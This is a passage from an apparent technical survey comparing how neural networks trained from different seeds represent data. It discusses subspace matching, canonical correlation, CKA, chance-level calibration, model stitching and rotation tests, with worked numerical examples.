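| Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|
| $x_1 = a$ | $y_1 = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| $x_2 = b$ | $y_2 = (a-b)/2 + d/\sqrt{2}$ |
| $x_3 = c$ | $y_3 = (a-b)/2 - d/\sqrt{2}$ |

All six activation vectors have length 1, so each distance equals the relative error. With a tolerance of 0.3, the algorithm runs as follows.

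| Step | Neurons tested | Predicted from | Errors | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | $y_1, y_2, y_3$ | 0, 0, 1 | $x_3$ |
| 2 | $y_1, y_2, y_3$ | $x_1, x_2$ | 0, 0.71, 0.71 | $y_2, y_3$ |
| 3 | $x_1, x_2$ | $y_1$ | 0.71, 0.71 | $x_1, x_2$ |
| 4 | $y_1$ | nothing | 1 | $y_1$ |

In step 1, network 2 predicts $x_1$ and $x_2$ perfectly. But the prediction uses $y_2$ and $y_3$, and once these are deleted, $x_1$ and $x_2$ fail and are deleted too. No neurons remain to match $y_1$, so the final score is 0, even though the two layers share two of their three dimensions and the best linear map in either direction accounts for two thirds of the variance.

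If network 2's neurons are instead $a$, $b$ and $d$, they span the same space as before, but the algorithm deletes only $c$ and $d$, and the score is 4/6, or 0.67. So the score depends on how a layer's neurons divide up its space, as well as on the space itself. Klabunde and colleagues list the measure as unchanged by any invertible linear map, reasoning that such a map does not change the subspaces. That is true of the span of the whole layer, but not of the spans of subsets of its neurons, which the measure also uses. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) classifies it more accurately, among methods that align neurons.

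To find simple matches, Wang and colleagues start from the maximum match and choose one neuron to keep. They try removing each of the other neurons in turn, rerun the deletion algorithm on the rest, and accept the smaller match if it still contains the chosen neuron. The final match contains no smaller match that includes that neuron. With a tolerance above zero, the number of simple matches can grow exponentially with the size of the layer, so in the experiments they sampled simple matches by running this search several times from every neuron.

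### What Wang and colleagues found

Wang and colleagues trained two families of image classifiers, VGG and ResNet, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, while ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 91.1% for an 11-layer VGG to 95.3% for a 34-layer ResNet. For each setting, they trained five networks from different seeds and recorded the outputs after the ReLU on validation images. They averaged the score over all pairs of networks, and the score varied little from pair to pair.

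Most convolutional layers had a very low maximum matching similarity, almost zero in the deeper networks. Similarity was higher in layers near the input and, in the CIFAR-10 networks, in layers near the output. It did not rise near the output of the 16-layer VGG on ImageNet.

Even where the maximum match was large, few of the simple matches within it were small. Wang and colleagues show the sizes of the simple matches for two layers. In a layer near the output, at a tolerance of 0.152, the maximum match included 118 neurons of one network, and the simple matches had sizes of roughly 85 to 110. Near the input, at a tolerance of 0.3, the maximum match included 44 neurons, and the simple matches ranged up to about 40, with few small ones. They concluded that almost no single neurons or small sets of neurons learn similar representations. They did find a few small simple matches in fully connected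 layers, and published the images that most activate the neurons in them.

Much of the apparent contradiction between this result and the close one-to-one pairs in AlexNet's first layer comes from the threshold. At a tolerance of 0.3, a pair needs a correlation of about 0.95, and many pairs that are recognisably the same edge detector could fall short of that. The small groups in AlexNet's early layers would also miss the threshold, because linear maps left about a third of the variance in conv1 unexplained, a relative error of 0.57 for a typical neuron.

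Wang and colleagues attribute the higher scores at both ends of the network to external factors that the networks share. Near the input, both networks receive the same images, and each filter has so few weights that its possible outputs fill only a small space. For example, a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so before the ReLU, a layer of 64 such filters spans at most 28 dimensions, including one for the constant. Two such layers would generally span the same 28 dimensions even with random weights. The ReLU complicates this, but untrained networks would still show some similarity.

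Comparisons with untrained networks also suggest that a high score is not by itself a sign of shared learning. Two untrained networks were somewhat similar, while a trained and an untrained network were much less so. Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity between untrained networks to random weights drawn from the same distribution. But neither chance nor overfitting can explain the low scores in the middle layers, because predicting neurons on the same inputs used for the fit can only make matches easier to find.

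They explain the rise in similarity near the output by arguing that accurate networks must have similar outputs, and that outputs computed by a linear map can be similar only if the layer before is similar too. They attribute the absence of this rise in the ImageNet networks to those networks' relatively low accuracy. This argument is incomplete, as an example below will show.

### Whether the networks or the measure are at fault

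Wang and colleagues left open whether two networks learn completely different representations, in which case interpretability needs rethinking, or whether subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity and the right one still has to be found. Several properties of subspace matching suggest that the measure is at least part of the problem.

The test is strict partly because of its tolerance. A layer can predict most of another layer's variance and still miss the tolerance for every neuron. Dong, Liu and Hu (2019), in *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex*, measured how much of the variance in one network's second-to-last layer could be explained by a linear map from a network trained from another seed. They wanted to know whether networks trained to classify images give a unique model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. The averages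 ranged from 63% to 88% for five designs on CIFAR-10, and from 54% to 66% for three designs on CIFAR-100. If the unexplained variance were spread evenly over the neurons, the relative errors on CIFAR-10 would be between 0.35 and 0.60. At a tolerance of 0.3, the test would delete all of those neurons in the first round.

Dong and colleagues also cite the 2018 experiments as evidence that a linear map can't reasonably approximate most neurons in a layer, but the experiments don't show this. In the example above, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both exact weighted sums of network 2's neurons, yet both end up outside the maximum match. A neuron may be left out of the match simply because its predictors failed their own test.

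The test also gives a nearly inactive neuron as much weight as a highly active one, because it measures error relative to each neuron's own length and counts each neuron once. If 20 of a layer's 100 neurons carry 95% of the variance and match perfectly, while the other 80 don't match at all, the similarity is only 0.2. Real layers may be somewhat like this. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds shared mainly their directions of highest variance. In the second-to-last layer, which had 64 neurons, the shared subspace had only about ten dimensions, as many as there are classes. At a tolerance of 0.3, a neuron that mixes these shared directions with directions the other network lacks fails to match if the unshared part exceeds 9% of its squared length.

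Counting all neurons equally is still defensible. Rescaling a ReLU neuron and compensating in the next layer leaves both the network's output and the matching score unchanged, but it would change a score weighted by variance. High variance also doesn't guarantee that a neuron has much effect on later layers.

### A reply that overreaches

Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, answered that two hidden layers can have no subspace match and yet span isomorphic subspaces, which should perhaps be regarded as identical. Two vector spaces are isomorphic if some invertible linear map turns one into the other. But any two subspaces of the same finite dimension are isomorphic, whatever they contain. A neuron that detects faces and a neuron that outputs noise each span a line, and all lines are isomorphic. To treat two subspaces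 as identical, we need an invertible linear map that turns one network's response to each input into the other's response to the same input, and isomorphism alone doesn't guarantee such a map.

Johnson's note also gives an example of two small networks that Johnson says have identical outputs and no match in the hidden layer, but the printed weights give a different result. Each network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs, and Johnson tests them on the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The hidden activation vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 0) in one network, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the other. Three of the four neurons match exactly, so the similarity is 0.75. The outputs also differ, since one network gives 0 on both inputs and the other gives 1 and −1.

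Johnson's point is still correct, as a different example shows. Suppose that on four inputs the hidden neurons of one network output (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), and those of another output (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). If the output neuron adds up the two hidden neurons, both networks give (2, 1, 1, 0). But predicting any of the four hidden neurons from the other network's hidden neurons leaves a relative error of at least 0.5, so at a tolerance of 0.3 the similarity is 0. A conference reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper had asked about this kind of case, in which a combination of all the neurons in one layer equals a combination of all the neurons in the other, but no smaller groups match.

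This example also weakens the explanation for the high scores near the output. Identical outputs guarantee only that both layers' spans contain the output directions, of which there are at most ten on CIFAR-10. They don't force individual neurons to match. Something else must align the other directions in the CIFAR-10 networks, and low accuracy may not be why the scores don't rise near the output on ImageNet.

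### A repaired version

Liwei Wang, first author of the 2018 paper, returned to the problem two years later in *Transferred Discrepancy* (Feng, Zhai and colleagues, 2020). He and his coauthors observed that two reasonable measures had led to opposite conclusions. Networks trained from different seeds were utterly different by maximum matching but almost identical by CKA, a score that gives more weight to high-variance directions.

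Feng and colleagues analysed a modified maximum match. They first replace each layer's neurons with uncorrelated weighted sums of equal variance. They then compare the layers through their canonical correlations $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ Here $\sigma_1$ is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of one layer's neurons and any weighted sum of the other's, $\sigma_2$ is the highest that remains for sums uncorrelated with that first pair, and so on. Let $k$ be the largest number for which

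$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{k} \ge 1-\varepsilon^2$$

For two layers of $p$ neurons each, they proved that the expected score is at most $k/p$. With a tolerance of 0.3, the $k$ best squared correlations must average at least 0.91. For two 32-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, only a small fraction of the correlations exceeded 0.6, so the score had to be low.

Canonical correlations bear directly on the question that Wang and colleagues left open, because they don't depend on how the neurons divide up the space and computing them involves no cascade of deletions. If most of them are small, most directions in one layer have no close linear counterpart in the other. However, the equal-variance step inflates directions in which the layer hardly varies, and differences there may matter little. For pairs of ResNets trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with its ten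 classes merged into five, the squared canonical correlations averaged only 0.30, while CKA was 0.92.

To find out which differences matter, Feng and colleagues froze each network, trained a new output layer on it for some task, and measured the share of test images on which the two networks disagreed. Networks trained on the five merged classes disagreed on 4.4% of images when the task was the same five classes, but on 21.4% when it was the original ten. For networks trained on only two classes, animals and vehicles, the disagreement rose from 1.6% on that task to 37.5% on the original ten. If the frozen layers had spanned the same space, the new output layers could have made the same predictions on every task. The two networks evidently share most of the information their training task required and differ more in the rest, some of which a new task can use.

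## Comparing whole layers by correlation, kernels and stitching

Subspace matching looks for groups of neurons within a layer. A simpler approach treats the whole layer as one group and measures how much of its span the other network's layer shares. The canonical correlations that Feng and colleagues used do this, and the field had begun using them a year before subspace matching. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) described a layer as the subspace that its neurons' activation vectors span, and compared these subspaces between networks trained from different seeds.

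### Which directions to count

Two layers of 512 neurons have 512 canonical correlations, which a single score has to combine. A plain average weights every direction equally, even those in which the layer hardly varies. SVCCA removes these low-variance directions first. It finds each layer's principal directions, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of neurons ordered by variance, and keeps enough of the top ones to account for 99% of the variance. It then computes the canonical correlations between the remaining directions and averages them.

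Raghu and colleagues also tested whether the shared directions matter for accuracy. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, found the directions that matched best between them, and restricted a fully connected layer of 512 neurons to the top 25. Without retraining, accuracy with these 25 shared directions was nearly the same as with the full layer. When they kept individual neurons instead, chosen at random or for high activity, they needed far more than 25 to reach similar accuracy.

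These directions don't correspond to individual neurons. Keeping the 100 neurons most important to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping the 20 directions themselves. Raghu and colleagues inferred that each direction is spread over five or more neurons on average. Five is a minimum because directions that share neurons must each be spread over more of them.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argued that averaging still understates similarity because it counts noise. They compared a layer during training with the same layer at the end, and many of the canonical correlations were still changing long after accuracy had levelled off. The directions that settled early stayed put, while the others kept drifting. They therefore replaced the plain average with a weighted one:

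$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_j|$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the $i$-th canonical correlation, $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the corresponding direction in one of the layers, scaled to length 1, and $\mathbf{z}_j$ is the activation vector of that layer's neuron $j$. A direction that accounts for much of the neurons' activity gets a high weight. In synthetic data with a known shared part, the plain average fell steeply as the number of unshared dimensions grew, while the weighted average barely changed.

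They used this measure to compare groups of five networks trained on CIFAR-10. Some had the true labels, and others had labels shuffled once, which the networks could only memorise. In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In later layers, networks trained on true labels resembled each other much more than the memorising networks did, and two memorising networks were no more alike than a memorising network and one trained on true labels. Learning something general about the images evidently makes networks trained from different seeds more similar, though even those trained on true labels remained well short of a perfect similarity score in their later layers.

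### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues objected to canonical correlation for a different reason: it ignores the scale of each direction, which affects training. In simple linear models, gradient descent (the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce error) learns first along the directions in which the input varies most. Scale is also fairly consistent between networks trained from different seeds, which share mainly their high-variance directions. A measure that ignores scale would score two networks that share only their largest directions the same as two that share only their smallest.

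Their alternative is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activation tables of two layers, with each column shifted to have mean zero. In its linear form, CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\;\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The entries of $Y^{\top}X$ are, up to a constant, the covariances between each neuron of one layer and each neuron of the other. The numerator therefore adds up every squared covariance between the layers, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

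The same CKA value can be computed without comparing neurons directly. The calculation uses a table for each network, containing the inner products between its responses to every pair of inputs. Pairs that produce similar responses have high entries, and CKA measures how similar the two tables are. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, and the inner product is the simplest choice. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a kernel that gives more weight to small distances and mostly got similar results.

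In the earlier example with four pictures, Network A has neurons for colour and shape, and Network B has neurons for their sum and difference. Each of the four entries of $Y^{\top}X$ is 2.83 or −2.83, and their squares add up to 32, which is the numerator of CKA. In both $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$, the diagonal entries are 4 and the others are 0, so the denominator is √32 × √32, also 32. CKA is therefore 1, even though the networks share no neurons.

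Network C is Network A with the colour neuron's output multiplied by ten. Network D has the same colour neuron as Network C, but its other neuron outputs 1 for warm round and cool angular pictures and −1 for the rest. This pattern is uncorrelated with both colour and shape.

| Pair | Mean canonical correlation | SVCCA | Projection-weighted | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (rotated) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
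| A and C (colour magnified) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| C and D (half the space differs) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |

A and C span the same space, so a linear map can turn either into the other without error, but the difference in scale lowers their CKA score. C and D share only one of their two dimensions, but their CKA score is almost perfect because that dimension carries 99% of the variance. Their SVCCA score is perfect because the 99% variance cutoff removes the dimension that differs.

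Kornblith and colleagues worked out which changes to a layer leave each measure the same.

| Measure | Rotation | Rescaling the whole layer | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | same | same | same |
| SVCCA | same | same | same if the cut keeps the same subspace |
| Projection-weighted | can change | same | can change |
| Linear regression (variance explained) | same | same | same for the predicting layer only |
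| Linear CKA | same | same | can change |

The projection-weighted score can change under rotation because its weights are sums over individual neurons.

CKA's sensitivity to scale is a drawback because rescaling a ReLU neuron and compensating in the next layer changes the score but not the function. CKA is informative in practice because networks trained from different seeds tend to have similar scales, though the functions they compute don't require this.

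### Too many neurons, too few inputs

Kornblith and colleagues' more serious objection to canonical correlation is that, as already mentioned, no measure unchanged by every invertible linear map can distinguish full-rank layers with at least as many neurons as inputs.

Their proof constructs an invertible map from one layer to the other. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, where $p \ge n$ and the rows of each table are linearly independent. Adding $p-n$ suitable rows to $X$ gives a square, invertible matrix $X'$, and doing the same to $Y$ gives $Y'$. The matrix $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible, and $X'A = Y'$. The first $n$ rows of this equation give $XA = Y$. The map $A$ turns $X$ exactly into $Y$ even if $Y$ is pure noise, so a measure that doesn't change under invertible maps can't distinguish the two.

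Convolutional layers can easily reach this limit. Positions in one layer may have no counterpart in a layer at a different depth, so Raghu and colleagues suggest comparing such layers by treating every position of every channel as a separate neuron. A layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions then has 65,536 neurons, more than the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10.

### Finding the same layer in another network

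Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test for choosing between the measures. If two networks have the same design but different seeds, each layer of one should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each with ten layers, and counted how often each measure picked the correct layer, leaving out the output layer.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
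|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4% |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA (mean) | 9.9% |
| SVCCA (mean of squares) | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

With nine layers to choose from, random guessing would succeed 11.1% of the time. Most of the measures based on canonical correlation score close to that, but the plain mean scores far below it, so it must be systematically favouring wrong layers. Width is a likely cause, because a layer with more neurons can predict more of anything, at least by chance. These measures will therefore tend to favour the widest layer whatever they compare it with.

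A second experiment supports this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on the encoders of ten Transformer translation models, whose layers all have the same width, using 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words) as inputs. The mean squared canonical correlation found the right layer in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on which of four places in the layer they took the activations from. Linear CKA found it in 74% to 96% of cases and did worse than canonical correlation at three of the four places. The poor results on convolutional networks are therefore weak evidence against canonical correlation in general.

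The test shows that the networks share something specific to each depth and that CKA can detect it, but it doesn't show how much they share. A measure would pass even if it gave the correct layer a score of 0.3 and all the others 0.2.

How well CKA works also depends on the architecture. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers. CKA found the right layer 96% of the time in the ResNets but only 35% of the time in the transformers.

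### Dominant directions and chance levels

Kornblith and colleagues' own algebra explains why CKA gave Networks C and D a nearly perfect score. Write $\lambda_i$ for the variance (up to a constant) along one layer's $i$-th principal direction $\mathbf{u}_i$, and $\mu_j$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ for the same quantities in the other layer. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

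Without the $\lambda$ and $\mu$, the numerator would be the sum of the squared canonical correlations. CKA multiplies each term by the variances of its two directions, one from each layer, so a pair of directions with a tenth of the variance of another pair in each layer gets a hundredth of the weight. This is why Feng and colleagues could find a high CKA between networks whose canonical correlations were mostly low.

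Whether this weighting is a fault depends on what the low-variance directions do. Experiments by Raghu and Morcos suggest that many of them are noise. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) fed one network's activations into another through a linear map that could pass only 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Maps trained to preserve accuracy did better than maps fitted to preserve as much variance as possible, so some low-variance directions must still matter more than some high-variance ones.

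Missing chance levels are another source of inflated scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculated what happens when two layers have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that each has $d$ uncorrelated neurons of variance 1, recorded on $n$ inputs. With enough inputs the sample covariances would all be near zero, but there are $d^2$ of them, and their squares add up to $d^2/(n-1)$ on average. Working out the denominator in the same way gives a CKA of roughly

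$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers would score about 0.5. With 10,000 inputs they would still score 0.09.

CKA also inflates real similarity. Gröger and colleagues proved that if two layers share a fixed fraction of their signal and the number of inputs stays the same, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true value. For example, if half of each neuron's variance is shared, the true CKA is 0.25, but with equal numbers of neurons and inputs the measured value would be about 0.63.

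This casts some doubt on the finding, reported by several groups, that wider networks are more alike across seeds. Kornblith and colleagues saw CKA approach 1 as they widened their networks, but the inflation would also produce that result. The finding of Morcos and colleagues is less open to this doubt, because they compared a random subset of 128 channels from each network, whatever its width, and the wider networks were still more similar.

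Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure, based on 200 rounds of shuffling one network's inputs. The threshold $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, and the calibrated score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where $s$ is the original score and 1 the highest possible. A raw score of 0.8 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.6. If a study reports the best score over all pairs of layers, the shuffled comparisons have to take the best score too, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, and deeper networks offer more pairs.

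They applied this to the claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. In 204 pairs of models, compared on 1,024 captioned images, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. A more local measure, the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, stayed near 0.85. Its chance level is about 1% and doesn't depend on width.

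These models differ in design, data and type of input, so the result provides little evidence about how much two seeds of one network share. The chance level is also much lower for layers whose variance lies in a few directions. If ten equal directions carried nearly all the variance, the formula would apply with $d = 10$, and the chance level would be about 0.001 with 10,000 images. High CKA between such layers can't be due to having too few images, though it may reflect only those ten directions.

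Shuffling also doesn't rule out that the similarity comes from the shared inputs rather than from training, because it breaks every link between the inputs and the activations. Two untrained networks that see the same photographs respond to some of the same properties, so they would also score above this chance level. Kornblith and colleagues addressed this separately by comparing trained networks with untrained ones, and found much lower similarity than between two trained networks.

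### Joining two networks

Unlike these scores, stitching involves running the rest of the network. Lenc and Vedaldi used it to join another ImageNet classifier to AlexNet. An image passes through the first $\ell$ layers of network B, then through a linear stitching layer, and then through the layers of network A after $\ell$. Both networks stay frozen while the stitching layer is trained. In convolutional networks, the stitching layer works separately at each position, as the AlexNet maps did. When Lenc and Vedaldi plugged one network's activations directly into another without a stitching layer, more than 99% of the answers were wrong.

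Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used the method to compare seeds. Their measure is the stitching penalty,

$$\min_{s}\ \text{error}\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le \ell}\big)-\text{error}(A)$$

where $B_{\le\ell}$ is the front of B, $A_{>\ell}$ the back of A, and $s$ ranges over the allowed stitching layers. They trained pairs of networks of six designs on small photographs, including narrow, wide and very deep ResNets and a vision transformer. Stitching two seeds together raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points, at any depth. It worked about as well when the two networks had trained on different images. CKA between seeds, by contrast, varied a lot between designs and was sometimes close to 0.

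Csiszárik and colleagues got similar results on three convolutional designs and compared two ways of finding the map. Direct matching computes an exact solution for the linear map that best reproduces A's activations from B's. Task loss matching starts from that map and trains it to make the joined network's answers agree with A's. The trained maps lost almost no accuracy in a 20-layer ResNet, and even the worst case, just after its first layer, kept 80% of the original accuracy. Direct matching also did well at many depths, but accuracy collapsed at several others.

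Csiszárik and colleagues attribute the poor fits in AlexNet's deeper layers to training that got stuck, and starting from the exact solution largely avoids this problem. Together with the penalties that Bansal and colleagues measured, this is good evidence that deeper layers share much more than the AlexNet maps suggested, at least of what the task requires.

They also tried sparse maps, and direct matching lost most of its accuracy when 80% to 90% of the weights were zero. In a layer of 64 neurons, this would leave roughly 6 to 13 weights for predicting each neuron, while Li and colleagues' sparse maps for the early AlexNet layers used fewer than five. Csiszárik and colleagues concluded that two networks are typically not related by a pairing of single neurons or small sets of neurons. Maps trained on the task tolerated more zeros, so there are some sparse correspondences that fitting the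 activations alone doesn't find.

### What a small penalty proves

If stitching lowers accuracy only slightly, the front of B must provide the information that the back of A needs, in a form that a linear map can extract, even though the two never trained together. The two layers may still have different spans, because the stitching layer can discard anything in B that A doesn't use. Bansal and colleagues consider this an advantage and give the example of a layer with 1,000 additional neurons that output random numbers. These neurons would lower CKA, but a stitching layer can give them zero weight.

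Conversely, activations can change a lot without affecting the answers. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself, which works without changing the activations, and then trained the stitching layer to lower CKA while keeping the accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy. By this measure, the network became less similar to itself than to a separately trained one, since two ResNets from different seeds had an average CKA of 0.92 once stitched.

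Near the output, a small penalty is even weaker evidence that the two layers are similar. If B's layer already separates the ten classes of CIFAR-10 well, a linear map can send each class to a place in A's space that A's last layers classify correctly. The joined network will then be accurate even if the two layers have nothing else in common. Bansal and colleagues found that stitching an untrained front to a trained back gave high penalties, especially in later layers, so the stitching layer doesn't do the classifying by itself. But this control doesn't rule out that the map only matches up classes, because an untrained network doesn't separate them.

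Balogh and Jelasity found evidence that such shortcuts are common. They stitched networks to themselves at every pair of depths, using maps trained on the task, and accuracy was high even between layers that were far apart. A layer should be most similar to itself, but by this measure only 64% of the ResNet layers and 24% of the transformer layers were. Between networks trained from different seeds, the method found the corresponding layer 35% of the time in ResNets (12.5% by chance) and 10% of the time in transformers (8.3% by chance). Their explanation is that training the maps on the task produces activations unlike any that the receiving layers normally get, which those layers still happen to classify correctly.

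Direct matching doesn't use the labels, so its map can't learn to do this. When scored by how closely it reproduced the activations, it identified the right ResNet layer 92.5% of the time. On the transformers it managed only 25%, and every other measure tested also did poorly. A direct match that also preserves accuracy is therefore better evidence of a shared subspace than a low penalty from a map trained on the task.

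Stitching has also found sharing that the task didn't require. Bansal and colleagues trained a network only to tell animals from objects, then joined its early layers to the later layers of a network trained on all ten classes. Joining them anywhere in the first half of the network barely hurt performance. Feng and colleagues had found large disagreements between networks trained on such merged labels, but they attached a new output layer to frozen networks, while Bansal and colleagues used the trained later layers of the ten-class network to process the features. Early layers seem to keep distinctions that later layers drop when the labels don't require them.

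### Why spans might agree when axes do not

There is also a theoretical reason to expect shared spans, at least in the last layer before the output. Many classifiers and language models compute the probability of a label $y$ for an input $x$ as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

where $f(x)$ lists the final layer's activations and $g(y)$ the output weights for label $y$. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that for a large family of models like this, the function the model computes determines the representation up to a linear map.

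The core of the argument is short. Choose a reference label $y_0$ and take the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. The denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)$$

If a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same probabilities, the right-hand sides must be equal for every input and label. Suppose both models have $d$ neurons in the final layer, and there are $d$ labels for which the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ are linearly independent in both models. Let $L$ and $L'$ be the matrices whose rows are these differences in the first and second models. Then $Lf(x)=L'f'(x)$, so $f(x)=L^{-1}L'f'(x)$, and the same invertible matrix $L^{-1}L'$ relates the two representations on every input.

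The condition on the labels requires at least $d+1$ labels. A language model with 768 neurons in its final layer and 50,000 possible tokens can meet it. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 64 final neurons can't, because ten labels give at most nine independent differences. Equal probabilities would then determine at most nine of the layer's dimensions and leave at least 55 free. This is consistent with the roughly ten shared dimensions that Kornblith and colleagues found in such a layer.

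Two training runs never give exactly the same probabilities, and near-equality guarantees much less about their representations than exact equality would. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs models whose output distributions are arbitrarily close but whose representations are dissimilar. The construction scales up the output weights until both models are almost certain of the same label for every input. In an invented example, both models have one neuron, with output weights of 5 for "cat" and −5 for "dog".

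| Picture | Model 1's neuron | Model 2's neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Cat 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Dog 1 | −1 | −9 |
| Dog 2 | −9 | −1 |

Both models give the correct label a probability above 0.9999 for every picture, so their outputs differ by less than 0.0001, but the two neurons correlate at only 0.22. Larger output weights would bring the probabilities closer without changing the correlation. If the probabilities were exactly equal, their log-ratios would be equal too, and the neurons would correlate perfectly. Here the log-ratio for the first cat is 10 in one model and 90 in the other.

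Image classifiers trained until they are nearly certain of every label are close to this situation, so their agreement on the answers is weak evidence that their final layers agree. In language modeling, several next tokens are usually plausible, so similar probabilities probably constrain the final layer more.

Even when two networks give equal probabilities, the theorem doesn't determine whether their final layers use the same axes. As with word embeddings, multiplying the final layer's activations by an invertible matrix can change every neuron, and the output weights can compensate to keep the probabilities the same. Training could still favour particular axes for reasons that don't show up in the output probabilities. For instance, if the final layer ends in a ReLU, its activations can't be negative, but most rotations would make some of them negative.

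## Rotating a layer to test whether its neurons are special

Single neurons matched poorly in most of the experiments so far, and there are two possible reasons. Training may produce imperfect copies of the same neurons in every run. Or the neurons may be arbitrary axes of a space that the networks share, in which case the best-matched pairs are just the closest chance matches among hundreds of candidates. To distinguish these explanations, researchers rotate one network's layer at random and check whether the matching gets worse.

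### What a random rotation changes

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the activation tables of the same layer in two networks. The test multiplies $X_1$ by a uniformly random rotation $Q$ and matches the columns of $X_1Q$ with those of $X_2$. Each new column is a weighted sum of the old neurons. The span and all distances between inputs stay the same, so CKA, the canonical correlations and the fit of the best linear map don't change, but the matching of individual columns can. If the neurons are arbitrary axes, the rotated columns should match the other network as well as the original ones do.

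Network A from the earlier example has one neuron for colour and one for shape. If a second training run produces the same two neurons, the average correlation under the best matching of neurons, ignoring signs, is 1, and a random rotation lowers it to 0.90 on average. If the second run instead produces Network B, with neurons for the sum and the difference, the correlation starts at 0.71 and a random rotation raises it to 0.90 on average. A correlation of 0.71 is the lowest possible score for two such networks that share a two-dimensional space, even though it looks fairly high.

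### The chance level

In larger layers, chance matches are much weaker. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and is whitened, meaning the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A random direction is a weighted sum of these neurons whose squared weights add up to 1, and its correlation with each neuron equals the weight on that neuron. A typical weight is about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. The largest of 512 such weights is about three times that, so the direction's best correlation with any neuron averages about 0.13.

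A correlation of 0.4 between two neurons is therefore a weak match, because it accounts for only 16% of the variance. But it is nine times the typical weight and far above what arbitrary axes would produce, so neurons can recur across seeds even when they match poorly.

Real layers aren't whitened, so their chance level can be much higher. If ten equally strong directions carried all the variance of the 512 neurons, and each neuron were a random mixture of them, a random direction's best match would have a correlation of about 0.8. The test therefore rotates the actual layer instead of relying on a formula.

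Rotating a layer can give misleading results if its neurons differ greatly in scale. If one neuron has a thousand times the variance of all the others combined, nearly every rotated axis is almost a copy of it and can't match anything else. The matching score would then fall even if the other 511 neurons were already arbitrary axes. Scaling all neurons to equal variance before the rotation avoids this problem.

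### Soft matching

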